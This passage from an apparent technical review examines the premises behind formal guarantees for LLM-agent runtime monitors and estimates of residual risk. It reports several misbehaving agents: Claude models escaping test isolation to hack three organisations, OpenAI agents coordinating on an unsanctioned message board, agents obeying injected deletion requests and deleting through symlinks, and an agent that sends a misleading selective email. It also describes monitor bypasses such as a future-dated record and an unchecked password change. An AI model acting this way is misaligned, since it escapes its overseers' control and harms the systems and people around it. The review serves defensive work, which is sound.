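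The best evidence comes from running the same sequences of calls through the model and the deployed code and comparing the outcomes. Shivakumar and colleagues did this with Dyad's own quota functions, using stand-ins for its database and clock, and found that their model omitted refunds and resets. To test a callback, a developer can propose a call that the monitor must refuse and then confirm that the tool did not run, rather than relying on a log entry that records the refusal.

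### Effects that escape the monitor

The published note violates complete mediation because the publishing service never consults the monitor. A tool that the monitor doesn't cover causes the same problem. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a gate that checks an agent's requests to delete files. In three calls, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a code-execution tool that was not on the gate's list. The test environment returned a dummy result and executed nothing. But code can also delete files, and the test gives no reason to think that the gate would have controlled a working code-execution tool.

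A list of the agent's official tools is therefore weak evidence of complete mediation. It is better to list everything the agent's process can reach, including every password, network route and writable folder, remove whatever the agent doesn't need, and try to cause effects through the rest. Moon and Varshney, whose proof also assumes complete mediation, recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which limits what a process can reach. The guarantee then also depends on the sandbox working, and they mention a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

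Isolation failed in tests at two AI companies in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to three organisations' systems. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt's post of the same title (2026) reports that there were about 1,200 of these agents, running in separate sandboxes. As far as is publicly known, nobody had formally verified these systems, so the incidents are evidence about isolation assumptions, not about the proofs that rely on them. A false assumption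 can also go unnoticed for months, as it did at Anthropic, where the earliest cases dated from April and were found in July, when the company reviewed 141,006 test sessions.

### Wrong declarations and labels

A monitor's only information about a tool's effects is the tool's declaration. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this with a tool that deletes several objects at once, which they registered with fewer effects than it has. The monitor applied its policy correctly to the declared effects and allowed an undeclared deletion. To check a declaration, a developer can run the tool on test data and compare the state of the system before and after. The developer can also give the tool only the access rights that its declared effects need, so that an undeclared deletion fails even if the monitor allows the call.

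Labels can be wrong even when every tool runs as intended. In the report workflow, the monitor treats everything `Sanitize` returns as public because the developer declared that `Sanitize` selects only public fields. If one of those fields is a free-text comment containing a patient's name, the output is still labeled "public" and the monitor allows the email. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that changing a label doesn't remove secret content.

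A developer can test the labels by putting a unique made-up name in each test report field that might hold private data, then searching the public output for those names. This would catch a leak from the comment field, but it would miss a paraphrase or harmless facts that together identify the patient.

The address has the same weakness. The monitor takes Alice's address from the company directory without checking it, so if an attacker has changed her entry, the monitor sends the report to the wrong person while still following its rule.

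### When the rule is not the requirement

Writing a rule that captures a requirement is difficult even for experts. After Shivakumar and colleagues added the missing rule about `Sanitize`, their report policy still had a gap. An agent could pass untrusted text from `Other` through `Sanitize` and send the result to Alice, because the policy did not restrict what `Sanitize` received. Another rule, requiring the input to `Sanitize` to come from `Read`, closes this gap and still allows all six legitimate orders of the workflow. The monitor could not have supplied either rule, because the policy is its only information about what the user wanted.

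Leong measured a more general version of this problem. The agent had a valid permission to delete files in one folder, and it received a record with a valid signature that contained a malicious request to delete files there. It complied in 31 of 42 trials. No check failed, because the request came through an approved channel and the files were in the permitted folder. A rule about folders permits these deletions whether the owner wants them or an attacker has suggested them.

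Using a language model to write the formal rule introduces another source of error. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Most translations had valid syntax, so a tool could accept a mistranslation and check the wrong thing. Newer language models may do better, but a checker accepting a formula doesn't show that the formula matches the requirement.

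Rules about single actions can also miss what a deployer wants from a whole task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

A developer can test a property by asking people who know the requirement to sort example runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones without seeing the formula, then checking whether the formula sorts them the same way. The developer can also change the policy deliberately and check whether the verdicts change. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 such changes, and the verdicts stayed the same in 31 cases. Some of those 31 changes may be harmless, but others may affect a part of the policy that no checked property covers.

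### Misleading messages

Some harms are hard to express as rules about actions. Suppose a report contains five test results, three good and two bad. The agent emails Alice only the three good ones and writes that the product is ready. All the information is public, the address is right, and a reviewer has approved the message. The email satisfies every rule in the workflow, but Alice may make a bad decision because it omits the two bad results.

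A property that forbids this would need to refer to what is true about the product and what Alice will conclude from the email, but the model's state contains neither. If we added a variable called `misleading`, somebody would still have to decide its value for each message. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their guarantee.

Developers can still rule out particular misleading messages. If ordinary code fills a template with all five results, the agent cannot leave out the bad ones. The calendar agent's monitor could check that the time in an email matches the time in the calendar. These rules work because they compare the message with data the system already holds, and they restrict what the agent can write.

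For free text, the remaining option is to have a person or a second language model judge it. The checked property then becomes "nobody receives a message without approval", which a monitor can enforce. Shivakumar and colleagues state that their monitor checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it only once, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. The property would still hold if a hurried reviewer approved everything.

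### Tests that cannot fail

A check is *circular* if it decides whether a component is right by using that component's own rule. Leong found an example in the paper's own tests, which included 12 strings that disguise a path leading out of the permitted folder. A test should report a bypass if the verifier allows a path that is really outside the folder:

$$\mathrm{bypass}(x)\iff V(x)\wedge\neg S(x),$$

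where $V(x)$ means that the verifier allows path $x$, and $S(x)$ means that $x$ is really inside the folder. The original test worked out $S$ with the verifier's own rule, so $S$ and $V$ were always equal. The condition became $V(x)\wedge\neg V(x)$, which is never true, and the test would have reported no bypass even for a verifier that allowed everything. In the corrected test, all 12 strings count as outside the folder. The verifier still rejected every one, so the first result was right, but the first test had provided no evidence for it.

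A formal property can be circular in the same way. Suppose the developer of the constructed agent's original monitor had defined a violation as "the monitor allows a `send` while `read_private` is in its list". The five-call monitor would pass at every length despite its fault. A monitor that stores nothing would also pass, since its list is always empty. The model avoids this because $r$ does not depend on the list. Moon and Varshney reduce this risk by hiding the framework's code from the language model that writes the safety properties.

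Leong's later tests gathered independent evidence by running deletions on a real folder tree and comparing the list of files before and after each trial. The tree contained a symbolic link, an entry in the permitted folder that points to a place outside it. Agents tried to delete files through this link 34 times in 36 trials. The older check, which compares only the text of the path, would have allowed all 34 attempts, and a circular test would have counted them all as inside the folder. A newer check that follows the link refused them all. Under the older check, the system would have deleted files outside the folder in 28 of the 36 trials.

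Of the 600 trials that reached a language model, the gate recorded an allowed deletion in 151, and the file lists changed in the same 151. The lists don't depend on the gate's record, so they provide an independent check on it. But a list of file names doesn't show whether a tool has read a file or changed its contents.

Other tests fail to provide evidence because the attack never reaches the component being tested. Leong's wider set of attacks had 473 entries with one successful bypass, but 440 of them never reached the gate and counted as blocked by design. Only 33 actually tested the code. The successful one was a record dated ten minutes in the future, which passed a check for outdated records because its age was negative. (An attacker would also have needed a valid signature.)

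A test can also be vacuous because the agent never acts. In one of Leong's setups, the language model Llama 3.3 70B made no deletion calls in 100 trials with a malicious record, but it also made none in 100 trials where the deletion was authorised, so the absence of calls was not evidence of resistance. When Leong repeated the authorised trials with a final user message, "Yes, proceed", the model made the call in all 50. The original setup had stopped each conversation before the model would normally act. Every safety test therefore needs a comparison in which the agent should perform the action, for the same reason that Agenra searches for useful states.

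### Making assumptions someone's responsibility

A guarantee that depends on six premises is still useful, even though each of them can fail. An unverified monitor depends on the same premises, and its logic may also be wrong. A proof removes the doubt about the logic and leaves a list of specific claims about tools, labels and code. A developer can test each claim before deployment, watch for signs that it has become false, and make a person or team responsible for it. The assignments in this table are suggestions.

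| Premise | Warning sign while the agent runs | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | A file change or network connection with no matching entry in the monitor's log | The team that runs the sandbox |
| Tool outcomes | A result that the model doesn't include | The tool's developer |
| Tool declarations | A change that the declaration doesn't mention | The tool's developer |
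| Data labels | A made-up private name in public output | The owner of the data |
| Deployed code | The monitor and the model decide differently on the same calls | The agent's developer |
| Intended requirement | A complaint about a run that followed every rule | The person who set the requirement |

When one of these signs appears, the bounded guarantee no longer applies to the deployed system, even though the proof is still valid. The developer should restrict the agent until somebody has corrected the model or the system and repeated the check. The same applies after planned changes, such as adding or updating a tool.

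Naming someone matters most when the premise concerns a system the agent's developer doesn't control. The team that runs the publishing service may not know that a proof about an agent depends on which folders the service reads.

Testing and monitoring cannot establish all six premises with certainty. A search for unmonitored routes covers only the routes that somebody thought of, and a complaint about a misleading message comes after the harm. Some premises allow an early warning, however. For the shared folder, the publishing team can keep a harmless marked note among the agent's notes and set an alarm that goes off if the note appears on the web page. If they also run this test before each change to the service goes live, they can catch a wrong folder setting before it exposes a private note.

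## Estimating the risk that remains

Tests and alarms make a false premise less likely, but a deployer deciding whether to approve an agent also wants a figure for the *residual risk*, the chance of harm left after the check. A bounded guarantee doesn't provide one, because it rules out violations in the model up to the bound but doesn't show how often real runs go past it.

Suppose two companies use the constructed agent with its original five-call monitor, and both have checked it up to six calls. At one company nearly every run ends after four calls, while at the other a typical run takes 200. The same proof then covers almost all of the first company's runs and almost none of the second's.

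### A ceiling on the chance of a violation

Consider a single run and a single checked rule. Let $V$ mean that the run breaks the rule, $L$ that the run goes past the bound, and $F$ that at least one assumption of the model fails, for instance because a message leaves by a route that the monitor doesn't cover. If neither $L$ nor $F$ happens, the search has already covered the run and $V$ is impossible. A violation therefore requires $L$ or $F$, so

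$$P(V)\ \le\ P(L\cup F)\ \le\ P(L)+P(F).$$

The last step, the *union bound*, adds the probability of a long run to the probability of a failed assumption. This counts runs with both problems twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low, whether or not the two tend to occur together.

If 1 percent of runs go past the bound and an assumption fails in 0.1 percent, the chance of a violation is at most 1.1 percent per run. In a million runs, the expected number of violations is at most 11,000.

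The true figure may be far lower, because the calculation counts every long run as a violation. If only one long run in 50 broke the rule, the ceiling would fall to 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 percent. But justifying this lower ceiling requires evidence about long runs, which the bounded check doesn't provide.

If the surrounding code stops every run at the bound, $P(L)$ is zero and the ceiling falls to 0.1 percent. This cutoff is then one more assumption, so $P(F)$ has to include the chance that it fails or that something dangerous carries over into the next run. A proof for runs of every length has the same effect on $P(L)$ and the ceiling.

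*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to three layers of safeguards: one for the user's intent and policies, one for the state of the environment and one for physical control. If each layer works 99 percent of the time, all three work together at least 97 percent of the time. Layers that share a language model may fail together, and adding their failure rates then counts the same failures more than once. The resulting ceiling on the risk is still valid, but it may be too high to justify deploying a system that is in fact safe enough.

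The sum covers only the checked rule. A misleading email that follows every rule in the workflow isn't part of $V$, so the 1.1 percent ceiling doesn't limit how often such emails occur.

### Measuring the two terms

$P(L)$ is fairly easy to measure because a developer can count long runs in the logs without having to recognise violations. If 100 of 10,000 logged runs went past the bound, the estimate is 1 percent. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 1.2 percent.

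$P(F)$ is harder, since a failed assumption may leave no trace in the log. The developer has to compare the real effects of each test run with what the model allows, and will often find no failure at all. Zero failures in $n$ runs does not mean that the probability of failure is zero. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

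$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate could be zero, but these tests can't show that. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were above 0.1 percent, fewer than one in 20 such test series would have no failures.

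Small test sets can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a language model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 percent chance of giving none in a set of 313 prompts. Lowering that chance below 5 percent takes more than 2,995 prompts, and lowering it below 1 percent takes more than 4,603. The largest set in the paper's review had 2,100 prompts.

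Stricter reliability targets soon become expensive to test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that raising reliability from 99.9 to 99.999 percent cuts the failures in a million queries from 1,000 to ten. By the rule of three, supporting the 99.999 percent figure takes 300,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would cost \$57,000 at \$0.19 each, the cost of a multi-agent run in Xia and colleagues' experiments. The developer has to start again after a single failure or a relevant change to the system.

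If both terms are 95 percent upper limits from tests, each has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the deployer can be sure of only 90 percent confidence in their sum. Using 97.5 percent limits for both restores 95 percent overall, but it changes the rule from $3/n$ to about $3.7/n$, which gives a more cautious figure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism, which can distort a comparison between two options.

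A developer could also skip the formal check and test for violations directly. If 3,000 representative runs produce no violation, the ceiling is 0.1 percent, well below the 1.1 percent in the earlier example. Direct testing may therefore give the better estimate if the test runs resemble future use. Within its bound, though, the formal check's result doesn't depend on which inputs the agent receives, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

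### When clean runs are weak evidence

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are independent, that they resemble future use, and that the system stays the same. It also assumes that the tests detect every failure. If they detect only half, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

An attacker can break the assumption about future use by choosing inputs that the tests didn't include, such as a document that leads the constructed agent through the seven-call violation. Even 3,000 clean runs with ordinary requests give no upper bound on how often that attack works.

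The same document also makes the measurement of $P(L)$ unreliable. In ordinary use, 1 percent of runs may go past six calls, but under this attack all of them do. Past logs are therefore a poor basis for the ceiling when an agent reads text from strangers. A cap on run length works better because the attacker can't exceed it by changing the text.

Published zeros can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one reported result of zero or nearly zero from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks under Pass@30, which allows 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts per challenge varied from 5 to 30. None of these counts can simply be used as $n$. A "0%" reported without a denominator may also be a small nonzero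 rate rounded down. Because the paper selected one result per developer, it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

Runs can also share a cause of failure. Suppose 3,000 test runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails. The developer then has 30 independent trials rather than 3,000, and the upper limit is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This case is extreme, but *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that the failures of three small language models on mathematics problems followed systematic patterns. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives risk limits for multi-stage agent behaviour from tests without failures, acknowledges that its limits can fail when attempts share a hidden cause. They can also fail when the prepared test states differ from those in deployment, or when the agent improves from one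 attempt to the next.

Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that standard sampling theory doesn't directly apply to agent traces, partly because each step depends on the steps before it. The same instruction can also lead to different plans, which they treat as a sign that the process itself changes over time.

Because the steps in a run depend on each other, thirty runs of 100 calls each are not 3,000 independent tests. Whole runs can still count as trials if the requests are independent and nothing carries over between runs. Variation between plans doesn't by itself prevent this, since a die gives different results on each throw and still has fixed probabilities. Counting runs as trials is hardest to justify for agents with persistent memory, where one run changes the next, and for services whose users or language model change during the test.

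Statisticians have methods for some of these cases. Martingale bounds hold under certain kinds of dependence within a sequence, and methods based on e-processes remain valid as new data arrive but give wider limits. According to Bensalem and colleagues, nobody has yet extended these methods to runs of varying length with several layers of safeguards.

They also point out that a developer who updates the language model must re-estimate the probabilities from new traces. The update affects the two parts of the ceiling differently. A bounded proof that allows the language model any output still holds, but the new model may take longer to finish its tasks, so more runs may exceed the bound.

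### Probabilities in the model

A developer can also put probabilities into the model itself and calculate how often it breaks a rule. Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose this as *probabilistic bounded model checking*. For a rule $\varphi$ and traces $\tau$ of at most $k$ steps, it requires

$$P(\tau\models\varphi\ \mid\ \tau\in\mathrm{Traces}_{\le k})\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $\tau\models\varphi$ means that the trace complies with the rule. An ordinary bounded check allows no violations, whereas this one accepts them as long as their total probability is at most $\delta$. Runs longer than $k$ remain outside the result, so $\delta$ has to be added to $P(L)$ and $P(F)$.

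Luong Tuan and Sanyal call $1-\delta$ a "confidence", but in the formula it is the probability that a trace complies. Statistical confidence concerns how well the developer knows the probabilities in the model. The difference matters for the constructed agent. With the language model from the earlier example, which proposes `note` one time in twenty, the seven-call violation has a probability of about one in 14 million. The agent therefore passes the probabilistic check at $k=7$ with $\delta=10^{-7}$, although it fails the ordinary one.

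Suppose the developer estimated one in twenty from 1,000 logged proposals, of which 50 were notes. The 95 percent upper limit for the share of notes is about 6.3 percent. At that limit, the probability of the violation is about one in 4.6 million, and the agent no longer passes. Because the violation needs five notes in a row, raising the share from 5 to 6.3 percent roughly triples its probability.

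Luong Tuan and Sanyal suggest PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, but they didn't run the method on an agent. They rank it second of five levels of assurance, above simulation and below an ordinary bounded check. Luong Tuan founded the company that develops the platform their wider framework uses, which is another reason to wait for independent tests.

The main practical difficulty is obtaining the probabilities. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that estimates them while the agent runs. The developer defines the states and actions, and the tool records each transition. It uses the observed frequencies to build a *Markov decision process*, a model that separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain outcome. A model checker called Storm then recalculates the chosen probabilities at intervals, and the tool can raise an alarm when one crosses a threshold.

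Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which uses 14 tools to fix software bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25 percent. Storm can use such figures to calculate the probability of a successful fix or the expected number of cycles. A very high number suggests the agent is stuck in a loop.

This method is more useful for predicting common problems than for ruling out rare ones. If the agent has passed through a state 300 times without deleting a file there, the observed deletion rate is zero, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Koohestani acknowledges that the method can't prove anything about paths it hasn't observed. The result also depends on how the developer defined the states. If the states don't record how many notes the agent has written since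 a private read, the learned model can't predict when the five-call monitor is about to fail.

*ProbGuard* (2025) uses learned probabilities to intervene before a violation. It represents the agent's behaviour as a *Markov chain*, in which every next state has a fixed probability given the current one. In experiments with embodied agents and autonomous driving, it could improve safety while preserving task performance. A Markov chain's probabilities reflect the agent's usual choices, so its forecast may be wrong once an attacker changes those choices. With a Markov decision process, one can leave the choices open and calculate the worst case, which is closer to the assumption behind the constructed model.

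The evidence for monitors of this general kind is still limited. Dantas and colleagues report that in one study of household agents, runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent, leaving about a third of them. They gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade for certainty.

### When the monitor is unsure

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor can tell whether data is private. In practice, it may rely on a classifier that gives only a probability, such as a 20 percent chance that a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates how these probabilities combine over a run.

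In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and prepares to send the merged file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction failed. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

$$0.9\times0.1+0.2-(0.9\times0.1\times0.2)=0.272.$$

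But they may not be independent. The redaction tool might fail only on files like A, which raises the chance of a sensitive remainder from 0.09 to 0.1. File B might also be sensitive only in cases where that remainder isn't, so that the two risks never overlap. The worst case is then

$$\min(0.9,\,0.1)+0.2=0.3.$$

A monitor that blocks at 30 percent would refuse the message on the worst-case figure and allow it on the other.

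The gap can be much larger. Redacting the same file twice would cut the failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent if the two passes failed independently. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk may still be 10 percent. Multiplying failure rates can understate the risk when safeguards miss the same cases.

An exact worst-case calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that tracks only single facts and pairs. They prove that its result is never below the exact worst case, so using it may block more than the exact calculation would, but never less.

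The tests used runs from two benchmarks, Intercode and ATBench, leaving out those too large for the exact calculation. On Intercode, with a threshold of 20 percent, the method blocked every action that the exact calculation put above the threshold and no others. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 percent of the actions above the threshold. The method took 221 milliseconds on average.

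These scores measure agreement with the exact worst case, not leaks prevented. The researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well real classifiers would perform. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail, but an attacker could do that by hiding a name from the redaction tool.

The worst-case risk also grows over long runs, as the agent combines more data. If an agent merges ten files that each have a 10 percent chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the chance that the merged data is sensitive is 100 percent, compared with 65 percent if the risks are independent. The monitor would then block every message that contains the merged data. The developer can lower the bound with evidence of how the risks are related.

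A threshold also permits some risk with each message. If the monitor allows 1,000 messages, each with at most a 19 percent chance of containing sensitive data, up to 190 of them could be expected to contain it. A deployer has to account for the number of messages when setting the threshold.

### Two defences with zero successful attacks

A clean test result can come from code that makes an attack impossible or from a language model that happened to refuse. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two defences that both recorded no successful attacks. One blocks high-risk calls unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and also checks each call's arguments. The other adds a warning to the agent's prompt and uses a keyword filter.

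Yin tested both on 20 harmless tasks and 360 attacks, which covered 30 scenarios with 12 variants each. A further test used 576 combinations of task and attack from the banking section of AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents.

| Defence | Successful attacks, Yin's tests | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 20 of 20 | 4.3% | 86.6% |
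| Gate and argument check | 0% | 20 of 20 | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Prompt warning and keyword filter | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1.9% | 87.7% |

In Yin's tests, the language model behind the gate proposed the malicious action in about half of the attacks, and the code refused it every time. With the prompt warning, the model still proposed the action in 23 percent of attacks, but it mostly left the arguments empty, and no attack succeeded. That result depended on how this particular model reacted to the warning.

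When none of 360 attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.8 percent on the attack success rate. On AgentDojo, the prompt-based defence let through 1.9 percent of attacks. The rule's conditions didn't hold, because the 360 attacks shared 30 scenarios and AgentDojo contains different ones. A deployer who relied on the 0.8 percent figure would have underestimated the risk on AgentDojo by more than half.

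The evidence that the gate works better than the prompt warning is weaker than the two explanations suggest. The difference between 0.5 and 1.9 percent could be due to chance (two-sided $p=0.056$), and the gate gave no clear benefit on AgentDojo's travel, workspace and messaging tasks. Yin also failed to break the prompt warning in seven rounds of adaptive attacks. The AgentDojo figures are uncertain too, because an audit found 11 attacks that the benchmark's checks had missed.

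In all three of its failures on the banking tasks, the gate allowed a password change. Its code treated password changes as high-risk but checked only the call's recipient, and a password change has no recipient. A bounded check could have found this flaw with a single call if the model included the password tool and the rule prohibited unconfirmed password changes.
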